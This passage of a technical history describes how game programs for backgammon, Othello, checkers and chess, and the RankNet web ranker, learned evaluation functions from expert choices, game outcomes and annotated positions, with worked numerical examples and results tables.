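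This rule corrects some of the faults in Samuel's counts. It accounts for the size of each difference, and it makes little further adjustment for comparisons that the total score already gets right by a wide margin. In the five-position checkers example, Samuel's counts gave weights of 0.6 for centre control and 1 for the guarded back row, and the program picked the wrong move in the fifth position. Starting from those weights, four updates with the log-loss rule, applied to all five positions together with a step of 0.5, bring them to about 0.98 and 2.07. The book move in the fifth position now wins by 2.07 to 1.97, and the weights still fit the other four choices.

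Tesauro used standard back-propagation with momentum, which carries part of each weight change over into the next. In its usual form, back-propagation reduces the squared difference between the output and the target, not the log loss. For a single pair, both losses adjust the weights in the same direction, but the squared error multiplies the size of the adjustment by an extra factor of p(1 − p). When the network is confidently wrong, this factor almost stops it learning. If the chosen position is 5 points behind, p is 0.007, and the gradient of the log loss is about 150 times as large as that of half the squared error.

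### What the new training achieved

Tesauro left out positions in which the two sides had already passed each other, and divided the rest into five types. He trained a separate network with 289 inputs for each type, using about 1,000 positions, or 4,000 for the large default type, and tested it on another 200. He also trained networks of the older kind on the same data so that he could compare the two. In the table, "bearing in" means bringing men home and "bearing off" means removing them from the board at the end. The first five rows show how often the network's choice matched Tesauro's.

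| Test | Older training on scores | Comparison training |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing off | 82% | 83% |
| Bearing in | 54% | 60% |
| Opponent bearing off | 56% | 54% |
| Opponent bearing in | 60% | 66% |
| All other positions | 58% | 65% |
| Games won against Gammontool | 59% of 500 | 64% of 2,000 |
| Games won against Tesauro | about 35% of 100 | about 42% of 400 |

The new network had only about 300 weights, against 8,000 for the old one. Tesauro called its seven-point gain in the default category huge, and that category mattered most for the program's play. But seven points is only 14 of the 200 test positions, so luck may explain part of the gain. The five-point gain against Gammontool is better supported, at about twice its standard error. The gain against Tesauro himself could easily be chance, since the older networks were so slow that he could only estimate their result. He also reported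 that blunders had become rarer and less severe, and that he could now understand why the network made them.

Several things changed at once, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from learning from choices. The input had shrunk from 651 numbers to 289 and now covered only the final position. The network was also trained on every rejected move, whereas the old one had only three or four scored moves per position. The random targets were gone too, and Tesauro thought their removal might explain some of the drop in blunders. Some of these changes are linked. Without random targets, the old network did much worse because it learned nothing from the unscored moves, whereas comparison training gives each rejected move a real target. Training the old kind of network on final positions alone would have helped to separate the effects, but Tesauro reported no such test.

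More surprisingly, hidden units didn't help. The networks in the right-hand column have none, so each is a weighted sum like Shannon's. Samuel had done better with signature tables than with a weighted sum, and adding a layer of hidden units to Tesauro and Sejnowski's older backgammon network had raised its share of wins against Gammontool from 50% to 57%. Tesauro could not explain why the benefit disappeared under comparison training. Using five separate networks may have helped, since each could weight the same feature differently, much as Samuel's program did in its six phases.

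Keymeulen and de Gerlache considered training finished only when the network ranked the staff's choice first in every training case. The network could not meet this condition if the staff had made conflicting choices in what looked like the same situation. They recommended adding inputs to distinguish such situations, which works if the original inputs missed a real difference. If the staff were just inconsistent, it would be better to accept some errors. Under the log loss, one choice of a over b and one of b over a are best fitted by giving a and b equal scores.

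### RankNet

In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (2005), Burges, Shaked and colleagues at Microsoft used the same paired design to rank web pages. Their system, RankNet, gives each page a score, applies the logistic function to the difference between two scores and trains on the log loss. During training, RankNet processes one page, stores the intermediate results, processes the other page with the same weights and subtracts one set of weight adjustments from the other. This is equivalent to Tesauro's two halves with W1 = W2 and W3 = −W4. After training, RankNet scores pages one at a time, because running the network on every pair would be too slow for a search engine.

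Burges and colleagues did not cite Tesauro. They compared their update to that of a "Siamese" network, a pair of networks with shared weights that other researchers had used to check signatures. Keymeulen and de Gerlache had already noticed that Siamese networks resembled Tesauro's design.

Burges and colleagues discussed the Bradley-Terry model but considered it too restrictive, because no set of worths can make item A certain to beat item B and B certain to beat item C. RankNet accepts such certainties as training targets, but its predictions follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so they can approach a probability of 1 without reaching it.

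RankNet can also use a target of 0.5 for a tie, which pulls the two scores together. This could prevent the false preferences that arise when an expert picks one of two equally good moves, but someone would have to label the tied moves. In a test on artificial data, including ties made almost no difference. With 1,000 training examples, RankNet ordered 68.1% of pairs correctly without ties and 68.2% with them.

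The main test used 17,004 search queries, with up to 1,000 pages for each query and 569 features per page. Burges and colleagues measured the quality of the top 15 results on a scale from 0 to 1, with more credit for placing highly rated pages near the top. RankNet scored 0.477 as a weighted sum and 0.488 with ten hidden units, and the best competing method scored 0.460. The margin of error was about 0.01 for each score, so RankNet's lead is fairly clear, but the hidden units may not have helped.

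Their artificial data suggest two possible reasons why hidden units might not have helped Tesauro. When a random network with hidden units generated the correct ranking, a weighted sum and a network with five hidden units both ordered about 89% of pairs correctly after 500 training examples. After 2,500 examples, the weighted sum reached 90% and the five-unit network 97%. On a harder task based on random polynomials, hidden units added almost nothing even with 12,500 examples. Tesauro may therefore have had too few positions, or the interactions that matter in backgammon may have been too hard for his networks to learn from expert choices.

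RankNet led to two further methods, LambdaRank and LambdaMART. Burges reported in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (2010) that a combination of LambdaMART models had won the first track of that year's Yahoo! learning-to-rank contest.

Unlike Tesauro's preferences, RankNet's came from ratings of individual items. For each query, some of the pages had ratings from 1 for a poor match to 5 for an excellent one. Burges and colleagues turned these into 3,464,289 training pairs, counting a sample of the unrated pages as worse than any rated one. Tesauro had found rating items individually laborious in backgammon, though it is much easier to assign one of five grades than a score from −100 to +100. RankNet used only the order of the ratings, so a pair rated 5 and 4 had the same target as a pair rated 5 and 1.

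## Expert preferences and game outcomes as training signals, 1987 to 2014

Tesauro's 1988 backgammon networks learned from an expert's choices without using game results. Samuel's first checkers program had learned from its own games, without any expert choices. From 1987 onward, Paul Utgoff of the University of Massachusetts and his colleagues studied how these two kinds of training information differ and whether one program could learn from both.

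Utgoff and Sharad Saxena began with preferences in *Learning a Preference Predicate*, a chapter of the 1987 *Proceedings of the Fourth International Workshop on Machine Learning*. Their predicate, P(x, y), is true if position x is preferable to position y and false otherwise. Weaver and Baxter (1999) write in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* that the algorithm created a set of these predicates from a known solution. Such predicates suit best-first search, which keeps a list of the positions reached so far and always continues from the most promising one, because comparing positions is enough to find the best one without measuring how good it is.

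In *Two Kinds of Training Information for Evaluation Function Learning* (1991), Utgoff and Clouse defined a predicate P(x, y) that is true exactly when an evaluation function scores state x higher than state y. They used the term "state preference method" for any method that learns from such comparisons.

### From a choice to an inequality

Suppose the score of a position is a weighted sum of its features, w·F(x), where F(x) is the list of feature values and w the list of weights. If the expert picks a over b, then:

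1. The score of a must exceed the score of b, so w·F(a) > w·F(b).
2. Moving everything to one side gives w·(F(a) − F(b)) > 0.
3. The difference d = F(a) − F(b) is known, so the choice becomes w·d > 0, in which only the weights are unknown.

A set of records gives a long list of these inequalities, and standard methods for separating two classes of data can search for weights that satisfy them all. Utgoff and Clouse pointed out that if any weights succeed, infinitely many other evaluation functions would do equally well, so finding one should be easier than finding the single function that gives every position its exact value. They also noted that d is only as long as the description of one position, whereas Tesauro's paired network takes two full positions as input.

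Their correction rule leaves the weights alone if they already satisfy the inequality. Otherwise it adds a multiple of d to the weights, chosen so that the expert's option wins by exactly 1:

(w + c·d)·d = 1, which gives c = (1 − w·d)/(d·d)

The margin of 1 is arbitrary, since any positive number would satisfy the inequality.

In the earlier chess example, the master picked A = (2, 1) over B = (1, 3) and C = (0, 2), with pawns listed first and mobility second. For A over B, d = (1, −2) and d·d = 5. If both weights start at zero, c = 1/5 and the new weights are (0.2, −0.4). A now scores 0, B −1 and C −0.8. Since A also beats C, the comparison with C needs no correction, and training on this choice ends after one step.

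These weights also rank F = (2, 0) above G = (1, 3), by 0.4 to −1, although the master's choice left that pair open. The rule makes the smallest change to the weights that achieves the margin (measured by the sum of squared changes), so the answer for F and G depends on where the weights started:

| Starting weights | Corrected weights | Score of F | Score of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.4 | −1.0 |
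| (1, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| (3, 2) | (3.4, 1.2) | 6.8 | 7.0 |

All three sets of corrected weights put A one point above B and also above C. Starting from zero produces a penalty for mobility. Starting from Shannon's guess, which is (1, 1) in these units, keeps the mobility weight positive but makes it much smaller. The third start reverses F and G.

Unlike training on the log loss, the rule works badly when choices contradict each other. If the master picks B over A in another record, the weights change from (0.2, −0.4) to (−0.2, 0.4), and the next pass through the records changes them back.

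### Comparing the signals on the Towers of Hanoi

Temporal-difference learning adjusts the predicted value of each position towards the prediction made one step later, and the last prediction towards the game's outcome. Richard Sutton gave the method its general form in 1988, building on earlier ideas, including Samuel's. Utgoff and Clouse used a search tree to describe how it differs from learning from expert preferences. Temporal differences pass information up the tree, from later positions to earlier ones, while preferences pass it across the tree, between positions that were available as alternatives.

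Utgoff and Clouse compared them on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 7 moves with three disks, 15 with four and 31 with five. Every program scored positions with a weighted sum of yes-or-no features, such as whether the largest disk was on the goal peg. The score represented the remaining distance to the goal, so lower was better.

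The temporal-difference program looked at the positions one move ahead, took the lowest predicted distance, added 1 and moved its current prediction a tenth of the way towards the total. The preference program consulted an expert, in fact an exhaustive search for the best move, and corrected the weights wherever the expert's choice was not rated better than another position on the search list. A third program used both kinds of correction, but consulted the expert only when its last temporal-difference error was greater than 0.9, or nearly one move.

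| Disks | Measure | Temporal differences | Preferences | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Weight adjustments | 1,308 | 5 | 35 |
| 3 | Training trials | 107 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Expert queries | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | Positions expanded after training | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | Weight adjustments | 10,301 | 9 | 131 |
| 4 | Training trials | 496 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Expert queries | 0 | 30 | 14 |
| 4 | Positions expanded after training | 16 | 16 | 16 |
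| 5 | Weight adjustments | – | 11 | 409 |
| 5 | Training trials | – | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Expert queries | 0 | 31 | 24 |
| 5 | Positions expanded after training | 56 | 32 | 32 |

All the programs learned to solve the puzzle optimally, except the temporal-difference program, which failed with five disks. Its weights fell into a repeating cycle, and it expanded 56 positions where the others expanded 32.

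Utgoff and Clouse attributed the temporal-difference program's failure to the features. A weighted sum of them cannot give every position its exact distance from the goal, so the program could not match its training target. Such a sum cannot put all the positions in the right order either, but correct ordering is a less strict requirement, and the preference program found weights that were good enough to solve the puzzle.

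On a single pass through the puzzle, the combined program saved one query with three disks, one with four and seven with five. The totals with four disks were further apart, at 14 queries against the preference program's 30, because the preference program had gone through the puzzle twice, at 15 queries each time. The combined program also made far more weight adjustments. Its main attraction was that it relied less on the expert as its predictions improved, which could let it correct mistakes learned from a fallible expert. This experiment couldn't test that, because the expert was always right. Utgoff and Clouse also saw a risk that the error might rise for a while without the expert's help, bringing the expert back just when the program was about to improve on the expert's advice.

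### Neurogammon and TD-Gammon

Backgammon provided a much larger test. Tesauro had trained Neurogammon on records of expert games, using the positions of the men and hand-designed features as input. It won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. Tesauro then trained networks on games they played against themselves (*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, 1992). These networks started with random weights and received only the positions of the men, the side to move and the final result.

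He used a version of temporal-difference learning called TD(λ). If P_t is the prediction at step t, the weights change by

Δw = α(P_(t+1) − P_t) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇P_k, summed over k = 1 to t

Here α is the step size, and ∇P_k is the direction to move the weights to raise the prediction at step k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back each correction reaches. Suppose a network gives White a 50% chance of winning, then 55%, then 70%, and White wins. The last error is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. With λ = 0, only the third prediction gets this correction. With λ = 0.7, the value Tesauro used, the third prediction gets the full 0.30, the second gets 0.21 and the first gets 0.147. With λ = 1, the corrections to the first prediction add up to 0.50, the gap between that prediction and the result.

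Tesauro also used comparison training on networks with the same inputs, giving them over 15,000 positions labelled with his own preferred moves. On 500 test positions, these networks agreed with his choices somewhat more often than the self-play networks did. The games came out the other way:

| Match, 10,000 games each | Result |
|---|---|
| Best self-play network against Gammontool | won 66.2% |
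| Best expert-trained network against Gammontool | won 59.4% |
| Best self-play network against best expert-trained network | 55% to 45% |
| Best self-play network against Neurogammon | 50% to 50% |

The differences between the self-play and expert-trained networks are too large to be due to luck over 10,000 games per match. The weaker player had the higher agreement rate because a network trained on one person's choices can also learn that person's habits and mistakes.

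The best self-play network had far more training data, however. It trained for 200,000 games, or at least ten million positions at 50 to 60 moves a game, while the expert-trained network had about 15,000 positions. This is a real advantage of self-play, since a person couldn't label ten million positions. But the result doesn't show that a game's outcome is more informative than an expert's choice when a program has the same number of each.

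Adding Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the self-play network produced TD-Gammon, which clearly outperformed Neurogammon. An early version won 71% of its games against Gammontool and was still improving. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports the program's results against leading human players. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games in 1991, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0, which had trained for longer and searched two plies, lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games, after leading until the last game. The dice can easily swing a 40-game session by several points, but Robertie also judged the program's play to be extremely close to that of the best humans. TD-Gammon still relied partly on experts, who had supplied the concepts behind its hand-designed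 features.

### The ceiling set by an expert

Learning from more expert games doesn't correct the mistakes that experts share. Tesauro gave an example from the opening in backgammon. Rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 together begin one game in five. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played them by moving a man to a point where the opponent was likely to hit it, hoping to build a strong position if the opponent missed. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two men furthest from home more highly. Within a few years, tournament players had almost completely abandoned the old move for the split.

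Experts accepted the new move partly because of rollouts, in which a program plays out each candidate position thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. One rollout examined a play from the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and chose a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon rated a different play nearly a tenth of a point higher. TD-Gammon made the moves for both sides in that rollout, so its errors could have affected the result. The evidence for the new opening move is stronger, because players who adopted the split won tournaments with it.

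Imitating an expert can also lead a program into positions it plays badly. Tesauro found that his expert-trained networks copied his style of blocking the opponent, which often led to complicated positions that they evaluated poorly. The self-play networks preferred to run and attack, which differed from a human expert's style but led to positions they had practised. Runarsson and Lucas (2015), in *On imitating Connect-4 game trajectories using an approximate n-tuple evaluation function*, raised the same problem for Connect-4. When a function learned from another program's games starts choosing the moves, the mix of positions differs from the mix in those games.

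Tesauro concluded that a program that learns from experience doesn't need labelled positions, so it isn't limited by the number or accuracy of the labels. But in 1992 he also suggested that combining learning from experience with learning from expert choices might work better than either method alone, and he cited Utgoff and Clouse's work as preliminary support. In 1995 he mentioned another game-learning system that alternated short sessions against experts with longer sessions of self-play.

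It is less clear how much of TD-Gammon's success came from temporal differences. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) trained a network of 3,980 weights without temporal differences. They added random noise to the weights of the current champion and played the altered copy against the original. If the copy won enough games, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a program Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best networks won about 45%.

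Pollack and Blair attributed their result to self-play and to the nature of backgammon, in which the dice keep games varied and a losing player usually still has a chance. While the two sides could still hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85%, so a move could still affect the result. They thought their best networks were about as strong as Tesauro's self-play networks of 1992, though Tesauro partly disagreed. Pollack and Blair's networks still lost more games than they won against PUBEVAL, so the experiment shows that self-play without temporal differences can teach a fair amount of backgammon, but not that it can surpass training on expert preferences.

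### Better predictions and worse moves

The preference methods assume that only the order of the scores matters. By that standard, learning from outcomes has a weakness, because a network can estimate the chances of winning accurately and still pick the wrong move. Tesauro gave the example of two moves whose true chances of winning are 84.6% and 84.0%. A network that estimates them at 84.2% and 84.3% is accurate but picks the worse move, while one that estimates them at 71.9% and 62.1% is far off but picks the better one.

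He saw signs of this in simple endgames, where he could calculate the exact chances. The network's prediction error kept falling during training, but its move choices usually peaked after tens of thousands of games and then got worse. He thought the test positions might also have differed too much from the training positions.

Weaver and Baxter constructed a case where temporal-difference learning moves away from a perfect policy. Their system has two states, A and B, and gives a reward of 1 whenever it stays in B. One action leads to B with probability 0.8 and the other leads to A with probability 0.8, so the best policy is always to choose the first. If each step of delay halves a reward's value, this policy gives A a value of 0.64 and B a value of 1.44.

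The evaluation function has one weight w and one feature, which is 2 for A and 1 for B. It therefore scores A at 2w and B at w, and ranks B higher only if w is negative. The system spends a fifth of its time in A and the rest in B, so the average squared error is

0.2 × (2w − 0.64)² + 0.8 × (w − 1.44)²

The error is smallest, at 0.50, when w = 0.88, which gives A a score of 1.76 and B a score of 0.88. Every negative weight has an error above 1.74, so minimising the error guarantees the wrong order. Weaver and Baxter started from w = −10, which produces the best policy, and training moved the weight to 0.88, which produces the worst. A single expert preference for B over A would have required w to be negative, and Utgoff and Clouse's rule would have moved it from 0 to −1 in one step.

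Weaver and Baxter chose this feature to make the method fail, but they found a milder form of the problem in backgammon. They trained networks with no hidden units by self-play, and in about half of the runs the networks improved, became noticeably worse and then recovered to play well. To examine the decline, they let a fixed network play while a copy learned from those games. They estimated the true values of 2,000 positions by playing each one out 200 times. The copy's share of wins against PUBEVAL fell from 46% to 30%. Its prediction error rose at first, as expected, but then fell by half while its play continued to get worse.

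TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the difference between many good and bad moves. Tesauro's explanation was that it still played well because the candidate positions are similar. They all come from small changes to the same position, so the network tends to misjudge them by about the same amount, and the errors cancel when it compares them. The training doesn't guarantee this. In the two-state example the errors don't cancel, because the estimate for A is 1.12 too high while the estimate for B is 0.56 too low.

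Weaver and Baxter proposed STD(λ), which applies temporal differences to the gap between the state the system entered and the one it could have entered instead. Like comparison training, it compares alternatives, but it learns from rewards and needs no expert. In the two-state system, it moved the weight from 0.88 to about −0.98, recovering the best policy. It also succeeded on a simulated gymnast swinging on a bar, where ordinary temporal differences settled on the wrong policy. In that test, however, the evaluation function could represent only the observed policy and its exact opposite.

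The method works only for decisions with two possible next states, and it still depends on the observed player because it weights each state's value by how often that player enters it. If one state is worth 10 and the other 5, but the player enters the worse one 80% of the time, the target for the better state's value minus the worse state's is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, which has the wrong sign. The sign is always right if the player already favours the better state.

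### Othello from the same game records

Tesauro's comparison gave self-play far more data than the expert supplied. In *Imitating play from game trajectories*, Runarsson and Lucas (2012) instead trained preference learning and temporal difference learning on the same records of games from French Othello competitions, and preference learning did better. Runarsson and Lucas (2014) extended this work in *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello*, using 1,000 games for training and another 1,000 for testing.

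In Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs trapped between their own. Runarsson and Lucas used a weighted sum with one of two sets of features. The smaller set had 192 weights, one for each possible state of each square (black, white or empty). The larger had 6,561 weights for patterns covering four to six squares. They turned each recorded move into difference inequalities like Utgoff and Clouse's, again with a margin of 1, but fitted them all together with a support vector machine, a method that favours a wide margin and allows some violations. They also swapped the colours whenever White was to move, so that both players' moves trained the same weights.

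With the larger set, preference learning matched the human move in 53% of test positions, far more often than temporal differences did. The smaller set showed one reason for the gap. Corners are valuable because a disc there can never be flipped, and playing next to an empty corner is dangerous because it may let the opponent take the corner. Preference learning reliably picked up both facts, while temporal differences picked up only the value of corners. By the end of a game, the disc next to the corner has often flipped to the colour of the player who took the corner, so the final position no longer shows who made the mistake. Preference learning avoids this problem because it uses the expert's choice at the time of the move.

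The 1,000 training games also provided only 1,000 results, but more than 400,000 examples of chosen and rejected moves. When Runarsson and Lucas labelled each position as chosen or rejected and trained a classifier on the labels, it did worse than preference learning. One likely reason is that the best move in a bad position can look worse than a rejected move in a good one. The labels still rank the first above the second, whereas preference learning compares only moves that were available in the same position.

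The backgammon results had shown that matching human moves more often doesn't guarantee stronger play, so Runarsson and Lucas held a league of 17 evaluation functions, each playing 32,000 games and looking only one move ahead. The preference-trained function with the larger set beat every other entrant head to head. One of those entrants used the same patterns with weights trained by temporal differences, and an evolutionary search had selected the patterns for how well they worked with that kind of training. The preference-trained function beat its strongest rival, which had learned through both temporal differences and competition with other programs, by 1,134.5 points to 865.5.

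This is the reverse of Tesauro's result, perhaps partly because the games differ. Othello has no dice, and Tesauro had warned that a program playing itself without dice might explore only a narrow range of positions. But expert choices aren't always the better training signal in Othello. Its strongest program, Logistello, learned from the results of about 80,000 computer games, using about 1.5 million features and correcting many late positions by search. The league also excluded deep search, and allowing it might have changed the ranking.

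In a league with mostly weak opponents, the preference-trained function fell behind its strongest rival, which was better at exploiting mistakes. Runarsson and Lucas suggested that the rival's training had included plenty of bad play, while their own function had learned only from games between strong players, where the positions that follow a serious blunder seldom appear.

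## Chess and shogi programs that compare moves through search, 1982 to 2014

Chess programs search much further ahead than backgammon programs, so their choice of move depends on positions that may never appear on the board. To train a program on grandmasters' moves, a programmer has to decide which of these positions to compare and how to correct the weights when the program prefers a different move.

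### Counting the moves that outscore the expert's

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*, Thomas Nitsche was the first to describe this kind of learning for chess, in 1982. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, write the goal of such work as a number to minimise:

J(w) = Σ H(score of alternative − score of expert's move)

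The sum covers every alternative in every training position, w stands for the weights, and H(x) is 1 if x is zero or more and 0 otherwise. J is therefore the number of alternatives that score at least as high as the expert's move. Samuel had used a similar count to test his checkers program, but here the goal of training is to reduce it to zero.

The count is hard to minimise because small changes to the weights usually leave it the same. In the earlier chess example, the master chose A = (2, 1) over B = (1, 3) and C = (0, 2). If the mobility weight stays at 1 and the pawn weight is w, A scores 2w + 1, B scores w + 3 and C scores 2. The count is 2 when w is at most 0.5, 1 when w is above 0.5 but at most 2, and 0 when w is above 2. At w = 1, raising or lowering w slightly leaves the count at 1, so small changes don't show which direction is better. With a hundred weights, there are too many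 combinations to try them all.

In 1985 Tony Marsland replaced the count with functions that change smoothly. One of them squares the amount by which each alternative outscores the expert's move and adds up the squares. At w = 1, the alternative B outscores the expert's move A by one point, so the total is 1. At w = 1.1, the lead shrinks to 0.9 points and the total falls to 0.81, which shows that w should go up.

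But the sum of the squares can shrink without any improvement in the program's choices. If both weights fall from 1 to 0.1, B still beats A, yet the total drops from 1 to 0.01. If both weights are zero, every move ties and the total is 0, its minimum. Marsland added limits to keep the scores in a sensible range, but published no results from a practical chess program. *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, by Gomboc, Buro and Marsland, reports that he found it effective to push the recommended move towards the top of the list, but counterproductive to insist that it beat every alternative.

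### Comparing the ends of the lines

Suppose a master offers a rook, the opponent takes it, and the master then wins the queen. Right after the master's first move, the material balance is the same as it would be after a quiet alternative. A program that compares these two positions learns nothing about what rooks and queens are worth. It could even learn that the rook belongs on the square where the master left it to be captured.

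The solution is to search ahead after each legal move and compare the positions at the ends of the lines. A minimax search scores each move by the last position of its principal variation, the line of best play for both sides. In the example, the master's line ends with White a queen up and a rook down. If the alternative's line ends with level material and the other features are equal, the master's move scores higher only if the queen's weight exceeds the rook's.

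Searching ahead also lets the program learn more about the opponent's pieces than Tesauro's backgammon networks could, because the opponent's replies differ from one line of play to another.

Training is difficult because the lines depend on the weights being adjusted. Suppose a player can capture either a bishop or a knight, and the search picks the more valuable piece. While the bishop's weight is higher, raising it raises the score of the line by the same amount. Once it falls below the knight's, the search picks the knight, and the bishop's weight no longer affects the score. The score is continuous at the crossover, but its slope changes abruptly. Hoki and Kaneko proved that minimax scores are continuous whenever the evaluation function is, although some shortcuts that speed up a search can introduce jumps. The program therefore has to change the weights in small steps and search again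 at intervals.

### Deep Thought's grandmaster games

Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University built the chess computer Deep Thought, the forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue. Andreas Nowatzyk wrote its tuning program in the spring of 1988 and described it from memory 12 years later in *Eval Tuning in Deep Thought* (Nowatzyk, 2000). The training data came from 868 grandmaster games. Nowatzyk dropped the first few moves of each game and all the loser's moves, as Samuel had done with decisive games.

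Deep Thought's evaluation function was a weighted sum of about 100 features, with starting weights guessed by team member Murray Campbell. Deep Thought searched three plies after each legal move, followed exchanges further, and stored the search trees. The tuning program did not include the rules of chess, but it could go through the stored trees again with new weights.

If someone had known the correct score of every position, the team could have found the best weights by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. Nobody did, so the program used its own scores as targets and shifted them slightly towards the winner's choice. Nowatzyk called the shift a force. The early version worked like this:

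1. Score every legal move with the current weights.
2. Set the target for the winner's move a little higher than its score, by an amount f. Set the target for each of the n alternatives lower by f/n.
3. Find the weights whose scores come closest to the targets.
4. Repeat with the new weights until the winner's move stops coming first in more positions.

In the example with moves A, B and C, weights of (1, 1) give scores of 3, 4 and 2. With a force of 1, the targets are 4, 3.5 and 1.5. No pair of weights matches all three, but the closest fit is about (1.63, 0.67), which gives scores of 3.93, 3.63 and 1.33, so the master's move, A, now ranks first.

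Without a force, the fit returned the old weights, which was a check on the mathematics. When only the winner's move had a force, the scores inflated, so Nowatzyk added a balancing force on the alternatives.

The procedure increased the number of positions in which Deep Thought's evaluation agreed with the grandmaster, but it didn't really improve the program's play. Nowatzyk wrote that agreement and better play were "not really the same thing". He also noted that Deep Thought searched nine or more plies in a game, while the team could manage only three for tuning. Deeper tuning searches gave better weights, perhaps because positions at the ends of longer lines differ more from each other and show more about how the features trade off. The team learned more about the relative values of the pieces this way.

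The next versions made the force depend on how far the winner's move fell short. The team argued over whether a bigger error should get a bigger correction. One option gave bigger errors a smaller correction. The reasoning was that a small error might be fixable, while a large one probably involved something that none of the features could represent, so trying to fix it would only spoil the weights for other positions. For a similar reason, the program ignored any move that changed the score by more than half a pawn, since the cause was probably tactical.

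With these changes, Deep Thought matched more grandmaster moves and played slightly better, but more erratically. The team measured the improvement mostly in matches between versions of the program. The scores of good and bad moves also moved closer together. One possible cause, based on Marsland's squares, is that if large errors lead to large corrections, the program can reduce those errors by giving all moves similar scores. In Deep Thought this happened because the balance among the features changed, not because their weights simply shrank. Nowatzyk added another force to keep the scores spread out.

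The best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 iterations, but agreement peaked after 20 to 30. Some features came up so rarely that the program could easily give them the wrong weights, and Nowatzyk thought 868 games were too few for so many weights. The later iterations may therefore have been fitting peculiarities of those games. Measuring agreement on games left out of training would have tested this, but Nowatzyk described no such test.

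Late in the project, the team let Deep Thought learn whole tables of values, such as the bonus for a pawn on each square. Campbell found that some of the learned values matched known chess principles that nobody had put into the program. For example, the bonus for advancing a pawn rose more steeply near the centre of the board and tapered off towards the promotion squares. Learning the tables had a minor effect on the program's play.

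Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried the same approach in 1990 on Chinook, a checkers program. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, nothing they tried matched the weights they had set by hand.

### Tesauro and Deep Blue

Tesauro published a version of comparison training for chess in 2001. It compared the ends of searched lines, and its penalty for each pair of moves was

(σ(R(x)) − 1)²

Here x is the expert move's lead over the alternative, and σ is the logistic function from his backgammon work. R leaves negative leads unchanged and multiplies positive ones by a constant greater than 1. The penalty is close to 1 when the expert's move is far behind, 0.25 for a tie, and close to 0 when it is well ahead, so the total approximates Nitsche's count but has a slope. With a constant of 3, the penalty for a lead of 1 is 0.002, compared with 0.07 without R. Pairs already in the right order therefore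 have less influence on training.

Tesauro adjusted fewer than 200 weights. He found that following exchanges to their end during training produced better evaluation functions, and that weights learned with shallow searches still worked well in deeper ones.

Tesauro also applied comparison training to Deep Blue, which lost to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in 1997. Gomboc and colleagues report that his analysis of expert positions showed that the 1996 version gave too little weight to king safety. The king-safety weights were higher in the rematch, and later analysis confirmed that the change was important. But Hoki and Kaneko note that Tesauro did not explain the procedure or say whether it set any weights automatically, and Deep Blue's developers reported creating or tuning most of its features and weights by hand. Comparison training may have helped to find an important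 fault in Deep Blue, but the victory over Kasparov is weak evidence of how well the method can train a whole evaluation function.

### Ordering annotated positions

The methods described so far compare moves available in the same position. Gomboc, Marsland and Buro (2004), in *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, argued that this is too narrow for chess. A program that searches deeply has to correctly rank the positions at the ends of long lines of play, and these may be completely different in kind. TD-Gammon's errors largely cancelled out because its candidate positions were so similar, but a deep chess search can't rely on that similarity.

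They therefore used experts' judgements of positions instead of experts' moves. *Chess Informant*, a series of annotated games, marks positions with symbols for seven grades, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. Gomboc and colleagues collected 649,698 marked positions and looked at whether the chess program Crafty put pairs of them in the same order as the annotators. Their measure was Kendall's tau:

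τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order)/all pairs

Suppose annotators mark three positions as slightly better for White, even, and clearly better for Black, and the program scores them 0.3, 0.5 and −0.8. The program reverses the first two positions but orders the other two pairs correctly, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. A sample of 32,768 positions contains about 537 million pairs. Only the order of the grades matters, as with RankNet's page ratings.

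Crafty's τ rose from 0.21 with a one-ply search to 0.64 with a ten-ply search. Deeper search is known to improve play, so this rise suggested that τ measures something useful. Like Nitsche's count, τ has no usable slope, so the tuning program raised and lowered each weight slightly, measured τ after each change, and adjusted the weight accordingly.

Before tuning 11 of Crafty's weights, Gomboc and colleagues set them all to 50, which ruined the program's play (a bishop's normal weight is 300). After tuning, they played the program against the original from two sets of starting positions, counting a draw as half a win.

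| Iteration | Score in 60 games | Score in 400 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| 200 | 40.8% | 35.0% |
| 300 | 56.7% | 51.0% |
| 400 | 55.0% | 50.1% |
| 500 | 51.7% | 44.6% |
| 600 | 49.2% | 49.5% |

After 300 iterations, the program was about as strong as the version that Crafty's author, Robert Hyatt, had tuned by hand over years of play. τ kept rising after that, but the results didn't improve. They may have got worse, as Deep Thought's had, although the 400-game score recovered at the end and the 60-game scores have a margin of error of several points.

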